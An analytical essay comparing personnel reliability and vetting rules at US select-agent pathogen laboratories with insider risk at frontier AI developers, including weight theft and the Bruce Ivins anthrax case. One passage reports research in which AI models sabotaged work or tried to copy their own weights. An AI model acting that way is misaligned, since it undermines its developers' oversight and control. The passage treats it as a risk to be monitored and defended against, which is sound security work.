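# Personnel Reliability Programs in Select Agent Laboratories and Insider Risk at AI Developers

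## Who counts as an insider, and what an insider can take

A personnel reliability program is a formal system for certifying people for sensitive duties, monitoring them while they serve, and removing them if necessary. The US military first used such programs for people who handle nuclear weapons. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens now run a civilian version, and security researchers have begun to ask whether the companies that build the most capable AI systems need something similar. Locks, fences and firewalls keep out people without authorized access, but do much less to stop someone who has it.

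The best-known laboratory case began in the autumn of 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. The spores infected 22 people and killed five of them. In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, as the sender, but he had already died, so the accusation was never tested at trial.

From here on, "insider" means a person whose authorised access lets them do harm, whether by intent, under pressure or through carelessness. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses a wider definition. Its *Defining Insider Threats* counts anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of an organization's resources", which includes vendors and repair staff as well as employees. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, reserve the word for a person who betrays trust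 by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The British government's authority on personnel security used a similarly narrow definition for many years, then switched in 2023 to one much like CISA's. Martin and Mercer object that everyone is an insider under the new definition.

The wide definition of "insider" includes people who will never betray the trust placed in them, which is probably an advantage. Nobody can tell on the day people get their badges which of them will later betray that trust, so a term that applies only after a betrayal is of little use to someone deciding who gets a badge. Under the wide definition, "insider" describes a person's position and doesn't accuse them of anything.

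### Four kinds of insider

The US health and agriculture departments regulate dangerous pathogens through the Federal Select Agent Program. The program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* (2022) gives laboratories three examples of people they should worry about, who differ mainly in when they form the intention to do harm.

One type of insider is the infiltrator, who poses as a legitimate researcher to get a job and steal, release or divert a pathogen. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, calls the AI counterpart "candidate placement", in which an outside power gets its own person hired. Infiltrators already intend harm when they apply, so a check before access could find evidence of it. But a competent intelligence service will pick a candidate with a clean record.

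Another kind of insider is an employee whom someone else recruits or coerces. The guidance describes a person with access who, under coercion or manipulation, provides "access or expertise" to outsiders with malevolent intent. RAND lists bribery and extortion as separate ways to get the same result. This person may have answered every question truthfully at hiring. Martin and Mercer think the insiders who could do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside organisation. This is plausible because the employee supplies the access, and the organisation supplies the money, the planning and some idea of how to use what the employee takes.

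Another kind of insider is the employee who acts from a private motive. The guidance's example is someone with a legitimate need for access who misuses it after "a significant life changing event". That description is rather narrow. CISA describes people who want to "get even" for being fired or for missing a promotion or bonus, and others who steal company data in the false hope of advancing their careers. Such resentment can build for years without any event that a colleague would notice. If the FBI's account of the 2001 letters is right, their sender belongs in this group.

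The guidance defines the threat as a potential to misuse the agents, so its examples don't include a careless employee. CISA does include carelessness, and distinguishes negligence (knowing the rule and ignoring it) from accident. Its examples are everyday ones, such as letting someone follow through a secure door, losing a portable drive, or clicking a link in a fraudulent email. In a pathogen laboratory, a slip can cause an infection without anyone intending harm. Carelessness also helps people who do intend harm, such as an infiltrator who needs someone to hold the door.

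People do not always stay in one category. A resentful employee is easier to recruit, and someone who has hidden a security lapse can be blackmailed. The categories are still worth separating because a check at hiring can find an intention that already exists but not one that forms later.

### What there is to take

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin that the US government lists because it could pose a severe threat to human and animal health, to plant health, or to animal and plant products. The Federal Select Agent Program's *HHS and USDA Select Agents and Toxins* (2025) sets out this criterion and the exemptions for weakened strains and inactive toxins. A numbered copy of the list at UCLA has 63 entries, including abrin, a plant poison, and a bacterium that attacks rice.

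Some agents on the list are labeled Tier 1, a category the health department (HHS) introduced in 2012 in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review*. These agents present the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and have the most significant potential for mass casualties or devastating effects on the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. They include the anthrax bacterium, as well as the viruses that cause foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest, a cattle plague, because the tier covers economic harm as well as human deaths. Extra personnel rules apply only to people with access to Tier 1 agents.

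One person can cause a disaster with such material because living things multiply. Someone can remove a trace of a bacterial culture, leave the vial looking unchanged, and grow the trace into a larger quantity elsewhere. Counting vials will not reveal the loss. A toxin does not multiply, but the organism that makes it does, and the list includes both botulinum neurotoxins and the bacteria that produce them. The skill and equipment needed to grow and prepare a pathogen would stop most thieves but are a weaker obstacle to trained microbiologists, who are the people most likely to have access.

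The AI equivalent of the vial is a file containing a model's weights, the enormous collection of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

RAND studied weights because they hold the product of everything that went into training a model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs the model's architecture (its structure before training), but might be able to work it out from the weights. These prices are from 2024, and the gap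 between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it matters more than the exact figures. The thief also escapes any monitoring and usage limits the developer imposes on its customers.

As with the culture, the original stays where it was. Nothing goes missing, and the owner may never learn that a second copy exists.

The size of model weights gives AI companies one advantage over laboratories in preventing theft. A dangerous quantity of bacteria fits in a pocket, but the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so moving them over a network takes time and leaves traces. RAND adds that most work with a model does not require the ability to read out the full weights, so a company can have staff use them through interfaces that resist copying. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which aims to protect against the best-resourced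 state attackers, also relies on the weights' size. It would physically limit how much data can flow out of the enclosure that holds them, so that a theft would fail even if other defences had broken down.

Using a model without permission is less serious than copying its weights, because the developer can shut off access but can't shut off a copy. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one of the models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable. The route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of hearing about it. No weights left the company.

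An insider can also take knowledge of how a model was built. RAND's 2024 study points out that a model's architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", and that many more people need to know it than need access to the weights. A follow-up RAND study finds that algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress, are far harder to contain because they are scattered through code, documents, messages and people's heads. A company will therefore have a harder time counting the people who understand how it made its weights than the people who can copy them. Pathogen laboratories have the same difficulty, which is presumably why the federal guidance mentions coerced "expertise" as well as access.

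The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk to AI companies and that addressing this risk deserves serious effort. This is informed opinion, and only two of the 32 specialized in insider threats. Their estimates of how feasible bribery, extortion and planted candidates were varied widely.

### Four layers of control

Personnel controls come in four layers, each meant for a person whom the others could miss.

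A legal eligibility check stops people whom the law bars from access. For select agents, this check is the FBI's security risk assessment, which everyone who requests access must undergo, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*. A suitability assessment is the institution's own judgement of whether a person can be trusted with Tier 1 agents. It should stop someone who is legally eligible but whose work history, honesty or vulnerability to coercion gives grounds for doubt. Continuous monitoring, through records, system logs and reports by staff about themselves and each other, should catch people who were trustworthy when they started but have since changed. A two-person rule requires a second authorised person to be present for a sensitive act or to approve it, so that someone the other checks missed cannot act alone.

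The last layer, the two-person rule, works without the information about a person that eligibility checks, suitability judgements and monitoring are meant to provide. It offers some protection against honest mistakes as well as malice, since a colleague may notice the wrong vial or the wrong command, but it fails when both people collude.

Thiergart and colleagues propose versions of these controls for AI developers. Their draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, with more intrusive vetting and monitoring at each higher level, and requires dual authorization (the computing term for a two-person rule) for critical operations on the most sensitive models. They describe the scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, but leave open whether it would be enough without the government's help.

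Personnel security is less well proven than its long use might suggest. Martin and Mercer, who want more of it, call it an immature discipline compared with cyber security and say that many of its established practices have only limited evidence behind them.

### Departing staff, outside evaluators and AI agents

The definition of an insider is easy to apply to a microbiologist at the bench or an engineer on the training team, but harder to apply to some other people and to some things that are not people.

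When an employee leaves, the laboratory cancels their badge or the company closes their account, and their authorised access ends. CISA's definition still counts them as an insider because it covers anyone who "has or had" such access, and that seems right. A file copied in the final week can do harm a year later, and a former employee still knows where the alarms are. They therefore remain an insider for as long as anything they gained through their access can still do damage. The period just before departure may be more dangerous, because someone with a fresh grievance can still open the freezer. CISA revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that the new material includes advice on reducing the risk from adverse separations, meaning departures on bad terms.

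Outside evaluators raise a different problem, since their usefulness depends on their not belonging to the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models. The team's six members work with company equipment in company workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They see sensitive information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

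These six are outsiders by contract, but they have an insider's access, which is what matters for harm. CISA would class them as third parties, along with contractors and vendors. Calling them insiders does not imply suspicion. Their position is awkward, though, because the company they are there to judge also decides whether they are trustworthy enough to stay. How developers should vet them is part of the wider question of background checks for anyone who works close to the model weights.

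The hardest case is an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own while logged in with an employee's credentials. It can open whatever the employee can open, and the system logs may show only the employee's name. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that in government and other high-stakes settings the risk from such models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human staff. They note that most official definitions refer to "a person" and so may leave models out, and they recommend adversarial testing before deployment and continuous monitoring after it. Their evidence comes largely from research settings in which models engaged in sabotage or tried to copy their own weights, and they accept that behaviour in a staged test may not recur in ordinary use. Martin and Mercer extend their definition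 to AI by replacing "person" with "entity". Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned models, those that behave in ways their developers did not intend, as a distinct form of insider threat, though their draft contains no measures specific to such models.

CISA's revised insider threat guide covers AI as a means of deceiving employees but does not treat AI agents as insiders, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). The article quotes several security executives who consider agents the more urgent gap, though some of them work for firms that sell identity and access software.

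Some personnel controls also work on AI agents. A company can log what an agent does, restrict what it can reach and require a human to approve its riskier actions. The rest of personnel security does not apply, because an agent has no criminal record, no former employers to telephone, and no debts or relatives through which someone could apply pressure. It is simpler to reserve the word "insider" for people and to ask who is answerable for the agent's login. If an agent leaks a file because an employee gave it far too much access, the employee is a careless insider. If the employee told it to leak the file, the employee is a malicious insider. For the same reason, an approval that an agent issues under its user's credentials cannot count as the second person's approval in a two-person rule. The controls described below apply to people.

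## Security risk assessments and suitability assessments for select agent staff

Before a scientist can work with anthrax bacteria, the federal government decides whether the law bars them from access, and the institution that runs the laboratory separately decides whether to trust them. The government's decision depends mostly on a short list of easily checked facts, so someone planning a crime could still pass. People often lump the two decisions together as a "background check", which makes it easy to wrongly assume that anyone the government approves is trustworthy.

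The FBI's security risk assessment is required for access to any select agent, but a suitability assessment is required only for access to Tier 1 agents. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's 2024 annual report, 119 of the 230 registered institutions were registered for Tier 1 agents at the end of that year. The rules do not require the other 111 to run suitability assessments, though most presumably check references when they hire.

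### The people whom the law bars

Congress put the list of barred people into the USA PATRIOT Act, which became law in October 2001, when the investigation of the anthrax letters was only weeks old. It is a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, for a "restricted person" to ship, receive or possess a select agent. The current definition is in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The categories that date from 2001 cover anyone who:

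- is under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- has a conviction for such a crime
- is a fugitive from justice
- unlawfully uses a controlled substance
- is in the United States illegally
- has a legal ruling against them as a "mental defective" (the statute's term), or a past commitment to a mental institution
- is a citizen of a country that the US government has designated as a repeated supporter of international terrorism, and is not a permanent US resident
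- has a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces

In 2004 Congress added people who act for the government of one of those designated countries, and people who belong to or act for a terrorist organisation.

The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 introduced grounds that rest on suspicion alone. Under the provision, which FindLaw reproduces, the government checks whether any federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the applicant of committing a crime on the federal list of terrorism offences, being knowingly involved with a group that engages in terrorism or intentional violence, or being an agent of a foreign power.

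According to eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the online text of the health department's regulations, the government must refuse access to a restricted person, but may either refuse or limit access for someone under suspicion. It may also refuse anyone access if it finds this necessary to protect public health and safety. The annual report does not show how often officials use this broad power.

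Some of the categories are rather crude proxies for untrustworthiness. The conviction category depends on the maximum sentence for the crime, so it can include people who received only probation, and it has no time limit. The mental health category requires a legal ruling or a commitment, so it does not cover someone who sees a psychiatrist voluntarily, whatever they tell the psychiatrist. The nationality category excludes people because of their citizenship, regardless of how they have behaved.

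### From application to decision

Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, a registered laboratory may give access only to people it judges to have a legitimate need to handle the agents, and it makes this judgement before the FBI assesses them. The regulations define access as possessing an agent or being able to gain possession of it, so a technician who never touches the anthrax culture but can open the freezer needs approval. Cleaners and repair staff don't need approval if an approved person escorts them the whole time.

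Each institution's responsible official, who answers to the government for compliance, adds the applicant's name to the institution's registration. The federal program's information system then generates an identifying number, which the applicant writes on an FBI questionnaire, form FD-961. When the Federal Select Agent Program described the process in 2013, the official then reviewed and signed the form and mailed it to the FBI with two fingerprint cards. Later FBI instructions no longer required the cards for at least some applicants.

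The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group, part of the FBI's criminal records division, then checks the applicant against criminal, immigration, national security and other electronic databases available to the federal government, as the 2002 act directs. The annual report describes the whole assessment as "an electronic records check". The FBI reports what it finds to the health or agriculture department, which approves or refuses the applicant.

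An approval lasts at most three years, although the statute allows five and approvals lasted five years in 2009. A responsible official can ask the government to speed up an assessment for a good reason, such as a disease emergency or a short visit by a prominent researcher. An approved person can also have their status shared with another laboratory for a set period. If an institution ends someone's access, the responsible official must immediately tell the government and give the reasons.

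People designated as "restricted persons" can appeal. An early review by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI had set up a process for these appeals, and judged that the bureau was managing the assessments effectively. The review covered administration, such as processing targets and the correction of weaknesses in the program, which is easier to measure than whether the assessments keep dangerous people out.

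### How many people fail, and why

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to work with select agents. About 38 percent worked at academic institutions and 30 percent for the federal government. The program granted 4,210 approvals during the year, including renewals and counting some people who work at several institutions more than once. The FBI identified 18 applicants as restricted persons, about one for every 234 approvals. These are the latest annual figures in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* as of July 2026.

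Seven of the 18 restricted persons were in the country illegally, and six had a disqualifying conviction. Three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment, and one fell into the mental health category. None were restricted for a connection with terrorism or a foreign government. Four of the 18 appealed, and all four lost. The total was typical, since the FBI had identified between 10 and 30 restricted persons every year from 2015 to 2023.

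*Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, cites the extremely low rate of unfavourable assessments as evidence that institutions were already screening their staff very effectively. A sceptic could reasonably say that this conclusion goes too far.

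The refusal rate shows that few applicants fall into the listed categories. People who know they have a disqualifying conviction may never apply, and few trained microbiologists are probably fugitives. The rate can't be used to estimate how many applicants mean harm, because the assessment doesn't measure intent.

A records check misses anything that nobody has recorded, such as a grudge against a supervisor, a secret debt, or a threat to a relative abroad. A foreign conviction matters only if it is in a database that the US government can search. Unlawful drug use is disqualifying, but the assessment includes no drug test, so a user without a record will probably pass. A person's circumstances can also change before their approval comes up for renewal. The institution must immediately remove the access of anyone who becomes a restricted person, but it can do so only if it finds out.

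The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) notes that people accused or convicted in several major US terrorism and espionage cases had already passed screening. Bruce Ivins had also passed the checks that applied to him. The records check is still useful because it is quick, treats applicants at every institution alike, and enforces the list of disqualifying criteria that Congress wrote, but it can't replace a judgement about character.

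### The suitability assessment for Tier 1 agents

Since the 2012 rule took effect, institutions have been responsible for judging the suitability of staff who handle Tier 1 agents. The health and agriculture departments issued parallel versions of the rule. The agriculture department's version, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2012) from the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), includes the agency's replies to public comments, which show how it settled on the wording.

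The proposed text would have required institutions to ensure that people with access were "trustworthy" and behaved in a manner that upheld public health, security and the integrity of science. One commenter objected that such a subjective standard would be difficult or impossible to enforce. APHIS agreed and removed it. Under the final text, a person needs government approval and a suitability assessment by the institution before getting access, and must remain subject to the institution's ongoing assessment. The rule does not define what counts as passing these suitability assessments.

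#### Before access

The Federal Select Agent Program recommends that the pre-access review be a "whole person" assessment, in which the institution weighs favourable and unfavourable information together with any mitigating circumstances. It suggests looking at where the applicant has lived, worked and studied, and at their criminal record, CV, professional licences, visa status and references. Some of this is simple verification, such as asking a university registrar whether the applicant earned the degree. The questions for referees are broader and cover the applicant's honesty, judgement and emotional stability, any odd dealings with colleagues or conflicting allegiances, and anything that might make the applicant easy to coerce.

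A suitability assessment can consider an old misdemeanour that has no effect on the FBI's security risk assessment because it was not punishable by more than a year in prison. The institution can ask what happened, how long ago, and whether it bears on laboratory work. Applicants earn credit for candour if they volunteer the facts and lose it if they try to hide them. The guidance also suggests that several arrests, even without a conviction, may indicate instability. That inference is weaker, since an arrest does not prove an offence and the police pay more attention to some people than others.

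For supervisors, the institution may also look at performance reviews, complaints, how long their staff tend to stay, and what departing staff said in exit interviews. This seems sensible because a laboratory head can pressure junior colleagues and is the person they would normally report a concern to. The institution may interview any applicant to clear up gaps in the file and explain what it will expect of them.

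#### After access

The rule is firmer about people who already have access. The institution's security plan must provide for self-reporting and peer reporting of incidents or conditions that could affect a person's ability to work safely with the agents or protect them from theft. For example, a researcher might report starting a medication that causes drowsiness, or a colleague might report that the researcher has become erratic. It is unclear how often people actually report their colleagues.

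The plan must also provide for continuing monitoring. The Federal Select Agent Program suggests annual performance and health evaluations, periodic checks of criminal records and visa status, and periodic reviews of whether the person still needs access. Reviewing need may be the least intrusive of these measures, because an institution that removes access from people who have moved to other projects reduces the number of insiders without having to judge anyone's character.

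Staff with Tier 1 access must be trained in how to report concerns and how the institution handles reports. Institutions must also hold annual insider threat briefings that cover how to identify and report suspicious behaviour. One commenter wanted these briefings at every registered laboratory. APHIS required them only for Tier 1, where its concern was greatest, and let institutions decide whether to hold them elsewhere.

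An institution can refuse access after the initial review, or suspend or end it later based on new information. The Federal Select Agent Program also describes a voluntary "opt out" for staff who step away from Tier 1 work during a long illness or other leave. Institutions do not have to report this kind of opt-out to the government. That probably makes it easier for people to admit they are temporarily unfit, since a pause for illness doesn't create a federal record of removal.

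#### What each institution decides for itself

Much of the guidance describes what an institution "could" or "may" do. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* says that the regulations do not specifically require drug screening, credit checks or ongoing monitoring of medications and medical issues. Institutions must run an occupational health program for people with Tier 1 access, but they can choose whether to include medical monitoring in it. There is no standard form for recording an assessment.

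Federal inspectors read the security plan and any assessment records, and interview staff. At a minimum, they look for a formal description of the program and evidence that all the workers involved are enrolled and adequately trained. An institution with a well-written plan might well satisfy them even if it routinely approved everyone.

The FAQ recommends that a certifying official, ideally from outside the applicant's chain of supervision, confirm that each person meets the institution's requirements. A separate reviewer should then give the responsible official another perspective on access decisions. If an institution lacks the resources for a separate reviewer, the responsible official may also fill that role, but then makes access decisions without that additional perspective.

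Suitability assessments also vary with local law. The Federal Select Agent Program reminds institutions that the suitability rules do not override federal, state or local employment and privacy laws. A question that is routine for an employer in one state may be unlawful in another, so two laboratories that hold the same bacterium can have quite different standards for a thorough assessment and both be in compliance.

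### The stricter military program

Army laboratories have much less discretion. They operate under the Biological Personnel Reliability Program, which covers Tier 1 agents throughout the US military. *Security Standards for Safeguarding Biological Select Agents and Toxins (BSAT)* (2016), a Department of Defense instruction, sets out the program's requirements, which apply in addition to the FBI's assessment. Under the instruction, the Army may not add stricter security requirements without approval from a senior Pentagon official.

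The certifying official decides whether a person is reliable enough for Tier 1 work. The responsible official separately decides whether the person may have access to select agents in general. Both must agree before anyone handles a Tier 1 agent, so neither can approve a favoured colleague alone.

Certification begins with a federal personnel security investigation, which includes a credit check. A medical professional evaluates the candidate's physical competence and mental stability and reports to the certifying official. The candidate takes a drug test. The certifying official interviews the candidate, reviews their personnel file, and obtains evidence of their technical skill from employment or academic records and from former supervisors or teachers. Successful candidates sign an agreement to follow the program's requirements.

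Some findings lead to automatic exclusion:

- moderate or severe alcohol use disorder without sustained remission
- trafficking, growing, making or selling illegal drugs within the past 15 years
- drug abuse in the five years before the first interview
- drug abuse while enrolled in any personnel reliability program

The instruction makes an exception for isolated misuse of another person's prescription, which calls for an evaluation instead.

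Other findings call for a medical evaluation, after which the certifying official makes a decision based on the whole person. These findings include older drug abuse, alcohol-related incidents in the past five years, mild alcohol use disorder, a suicide attempt or threat, and any medical or mental condition incompatible with the work. If one of these comes to light in someone already certified, the official must suspend them immediately, before the evaluation. The official can also exclude someone for negligence, a poor attitude towards the program or untrustworthiness, without seeking medical advice.

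Medical monitoring continues for as long as a person stays in the program. Participants must tell the program's medical staff about any evaluation, treatment or medication, so that someone can judge whether it affects their reliability. They also take random drug tests and lose their certification if they test positive without an authorised explanation. Supervisors and certified colleagues must report concerns, and failing to do so can count against them.

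Under the instruction, a victim of sexual assault who wants the assault to remain confidential must tell the medical staff about any effect on their work. The medical staff can then recommend a temporary suspension without telling the certifying official why. This is a careful compromise, but the person still loses access after disclosing something painful, which may lead others to say nothing.

A reviewing official, usually the laboratory's commander or director, oversees the certifying official's decisions and can overturn them if the certifying official applied the procedures unfairly, inconsistently or incorrectly. Anyone under suspension must receive written reasons within 15 working days. They also lose access to lower-risk select agents unless the responsible official reviews the case and records a decision to let them continue that work.

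### The dispute over a national program

After the FBI named Ivins in 2008, the government asked the NSABB for advice on whether to extend something like the military program to every laboratory with dangerous pathogens. In its 2009 report, the board recommended against a formal national program and in favor of strengthening the existing measures.

One of the NSABB's reasons was that it found very little evidence that many of the assessments used in formal reliability programs could identify the people who pose an insider threat. These assessments can include psychological evaluations, polygraph tests, credit checks and medical examinations. The NSABB also thought that the controls introduced since 2001 had already addressed the problem appropriately, and that the risk, though uncertain, was likely to be quite small based on the historical record.

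The board also doubted that a model from nuclear weapons would fit biology. Nuclear material comes in discrete quantities that a guard can count, whereas bacteria multiply. Most select agents also exist in nature, so even perfect control of laboratory stocks would leave other sources. Nuclear weapons research was secret from the start and its staff expected strict security, while nearly all select agent research is unclassified and much of it takes place in universities.

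The board also feared that a burdensome program would drive good scientists out of the field or the country. It even suggested that strict rules could increase the insider threat by isolating select agent researchers from other scientists. That may be true, but the board raised it only as a possibility, and its demand for evidence should apply here too.

Instead of a national program, the NSABB proposed closing gaps in the FBI's assessment without slowing it down, and strengthening the culture of responsibility inside institutions. It wanted professional societies to keep their members talking about reliability. It also asked the government to shorten the select agent list or divide it by risk, because the same strict controls applied to agents that posed very different levels of danger.

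The board returned to the subject in 2011, after the government asked for specific practices that institutions could adopt. According to the summary in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility*, the board's advice covered strong leadership, responsible hiring and good management of staff. The board also called for assessing whether any new measure worked and what unintended effects it had. The report discussed video monitoring and the two-person rule as potentially useful at the local level.

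#### The case for stricter rules

The case for stricter screening at civilian laboratories is partly that military laboratories already exclude people whom civilian ones can admit. Someone who abused drugs four years ago and then stopped cannot enter the military program, but no select agent rule prevents a university from giving that person access to the same bacterium. If the military's exclusions are sound, it is hard to see why they should not also apply to civilian laboratories, especially since an infiltrator can choose to apply wherever the assessment is weakest.

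The NSABB's argument from evidence is a strong objection to a psychological test meant to predict betrayal, but a weaker one to a two-person rule, which doesn't depend on prediction. One commenter on the 2012 rule proposed a minimum standard for Tier 1 laboratories that combined video monitoring, a two-person rule for work and storage areas, and psychological assessment of staff. The NSABB's finding applies mainly to the psychological assessment.

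Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents in 2024. They reported nine losses, one of which they later recovered, and the other eight were record-keeping errors. The lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none took place, because an inventory can miss the theft of a tiny amount of culture.

The government already requires national vetting for smallpox. According to eCFR, anyone with independent, unescorted access to the virus must hold a Top Secret security clearance. Very few people need that access, and smallpox no longer circulates in nature, which removes one of the board's objections. Extending clearances to every Tier 1 laboratory would be a much larger undertaking.

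#### What the 2012 rule chose

The government took a middle course, making suitability assessments compulsory for Tier 1 but leaving their content to institutions. It had created that tier much as the NSABB suggested when it asked for a list divided by risk. APHIS drew on the board's 2011 report for its guidance. It told the commenter who wanted cameras, paired access and psychological assessment that it had considered and rejected those measures. It preferred general requirements that would suit laboratories of many types and sizes without unduly impeding research. Institutions could still adopt the stricter measures themselves.

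Some commenters thought the proposal too vague to improve security, and others feared that it would force them to break privacy laws or union contracts. APHIS traced many of the legal concerns to recommendations from a federal expert panel, not all of which it had adopted. In response to concerns about cost, it said it expected that most institutions already met the requirements and would only have to document what they did. This somewhat weakens the case for the rule, because it implies that the rule would have added little protection at most institutions. The rule would mainly have affected institutions without such procedures, and APHIS did not estimate how many there were.

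The compromise was still in force on 18 August 2026. The eCFR showed no change to the rules for the FBI's assessment since January 2017, and the Tier 1 suitability requirements remained in place. However, a revision to the list of agents took effect in January 2025. It moved Nipah virus, which causes a severe brain infection, into Tier 1, so laboratories with the virus must now assess the suitability of everyone who has access to it. The revision also removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people and that had been the agents most often registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. People who handle only those species no longer need the FBI's assessment.

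## Bruce Ivins, the 2001 anthrax letters suspect, and the checks he passed

Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The Army hired him in 1980 and let him handle anthrax until November 2007. He died by suicide in July 2008, while federal prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tried him for the 2001 letters.

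The FBI's security risk assessment, the Army's reliability program and the suitability rules for Tier 1 agents all date from after the letters, although commentators often treat Ivins's case as a failure of the vetting system. Only the older and much less extensive checks that applied to him between 1980 and the autumn of 2001 could have stopped the attack.

### Before the letters

Ivins first sought psychiatric treatment in 1978, two years before he joined the laboratory, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011). The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the government's main public account of the case, reports that he later admitted to investigators that he had stolen a fellow researcher's notebooks at the University of North Carolina in the late 1970s to get back at her. He also admitted burgling two houses of her sorority, Kappa Kappa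 Gamma, which he had been obsessed with since college. Nobody caught him at the time, so a search of criminal records would have found nothing.

In 1980 a civilian agency, the Office of Personnel Management, ran the background checks on the laboratory's staff. A panel of experts who reviewed Ivins's psychiatric history after his death found that he had named a psychiatrist on his disclosure forms, whom he had seen about a year before the Army hired him, but that background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. CBS News' *Panel*, an Associated Press article from March 2011, reported this finding.

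Once Ivins had the job, the laboratory depended heavily on what he chose to report. Doctors at the base examined staff every year, but a laboratory spokeswoman could not say whether they had looked at mental health before 2001. Ivins left his psychiatric history off his annual medical forms. emptywheel's *New Standard for Justice* (2011), a blog post otherwise scornful of the panel, reports that he put question marks beside some of the questions on a 1987 form, and apparently nobody asked him what he meant.

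Almost no law governed who could handle anthrax. In 1997 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began registering laboratories that wanted to transfer dangerous agents to another site, but it did not register other laboratories or any individuals. David Franz, who commanded the Army laboratory at the time, said that scientists did not need clearances to work with the agents, according to WYSU's *Anthrax Case Raises Concerns About Lab Security* (2008). Some scientists did hold clearances, which they needed to read secret intelligence.

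In October 1997 Ivins created a flask of anthrax spores labelled RMR-1029 and became its sole custodian. Investigators later found 14 withdrawals that he had not logged, and they could not use his log sheet to account for about 220 millilitres of the spores.

In August 2000 Ivins e-mailed a former colleague about "incredible paranoid, delusional thoughts". He also told a counsellor that he had mixed poison and taken it with him to watch a young woman play soccer. The counsellor told the police and a psychiatrist who had treated him, according to a Washington Post article in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2008), a digest of press reports. Ivins kept his laboratory access. Jeffrey Adamovicz, one of his supervisors, said that he and Ivins's other supervisors had never heard about any of this.

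The laboratory kept electronic records of who entered the containment suite where Ivins stored the flask, but it let people work there alone. Outside normal working hours, he spent less than nine hours in the suite from January to July 2001, then about 11 in August, 31 in September, 16 in October and about six in November. On each of the three nights before the first letters could have been mailed, he was there alone for more than two hours.

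Ivins told investigators that he went to the laboratory to escape a difficult home life. Before the second mailing he also had some legitimate work there, checking on mice in a colleague's experiment. The Department of Justice accepts that this explains short visits on five days, but considers several of the visits far too long for the task. As far as is publicly known, nobody noticed the change in his hours until investigators studied the records.

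### The checks that came afterwards

Besides the FBI's assessment and the Army's reliability program, Fort Detrick had random inspections in the years after the letters, and later constant video surveillance.

The date Ivins passed the FBI's assessment does not seem to be public. He must have passed at least once, because the law required it and he kept his access until November 2007. Approvals lasted five years at the time, so he may have needed only one.

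The FBI may have applied the rules correctly when it approved Ivins. He had no known conviction or indictment, and voluntary psychiatric treatment does not make someone a restricted person. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers professor who follows laboratory security, told the Washington Post in 2008 that the rules would not exclude even a person with homicidal tendencies.

It is also hard to tell when Ivins went through the Army's reliability program. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Biosurety Program*, the Army began its wider biological security program in 2001 and had implemented it through interim guidance by 2005. PBS's *Secret Reports* gives 2003 as the year the laboratory adopted it. FAS's *Army Issues New Regulations on “Biological Surety”* (2008) dates the formal regulation to 28 July 2008, the day before Ivins died.

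The laboratory required Ivins to enrol in its personnel reliability program, and staff needed certification to keep their access, so he presumably passed between 2003 and 2005. Investigators found that doctors had prescribed him antidepressants, antipsychotics and anti-anxiety drugs between 2000 and 2006. The program was supposed to detect this kind of treatment, but it relied on participants to report their own treatment and on colleagues to report odd behaviour. Its failure to remove Ivins is in some ways more worrying than the failures before 2001, when the laboratory had no such program.

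The Department of Justice, CBS News and the press articles that the USAF Counterproliferation Center collected give these dates for the rest of his career:

- December 2001: Ivins tested for anthrax outside the containment area without permission, found some and cleaned it up. His supervisors learned of it the following April.
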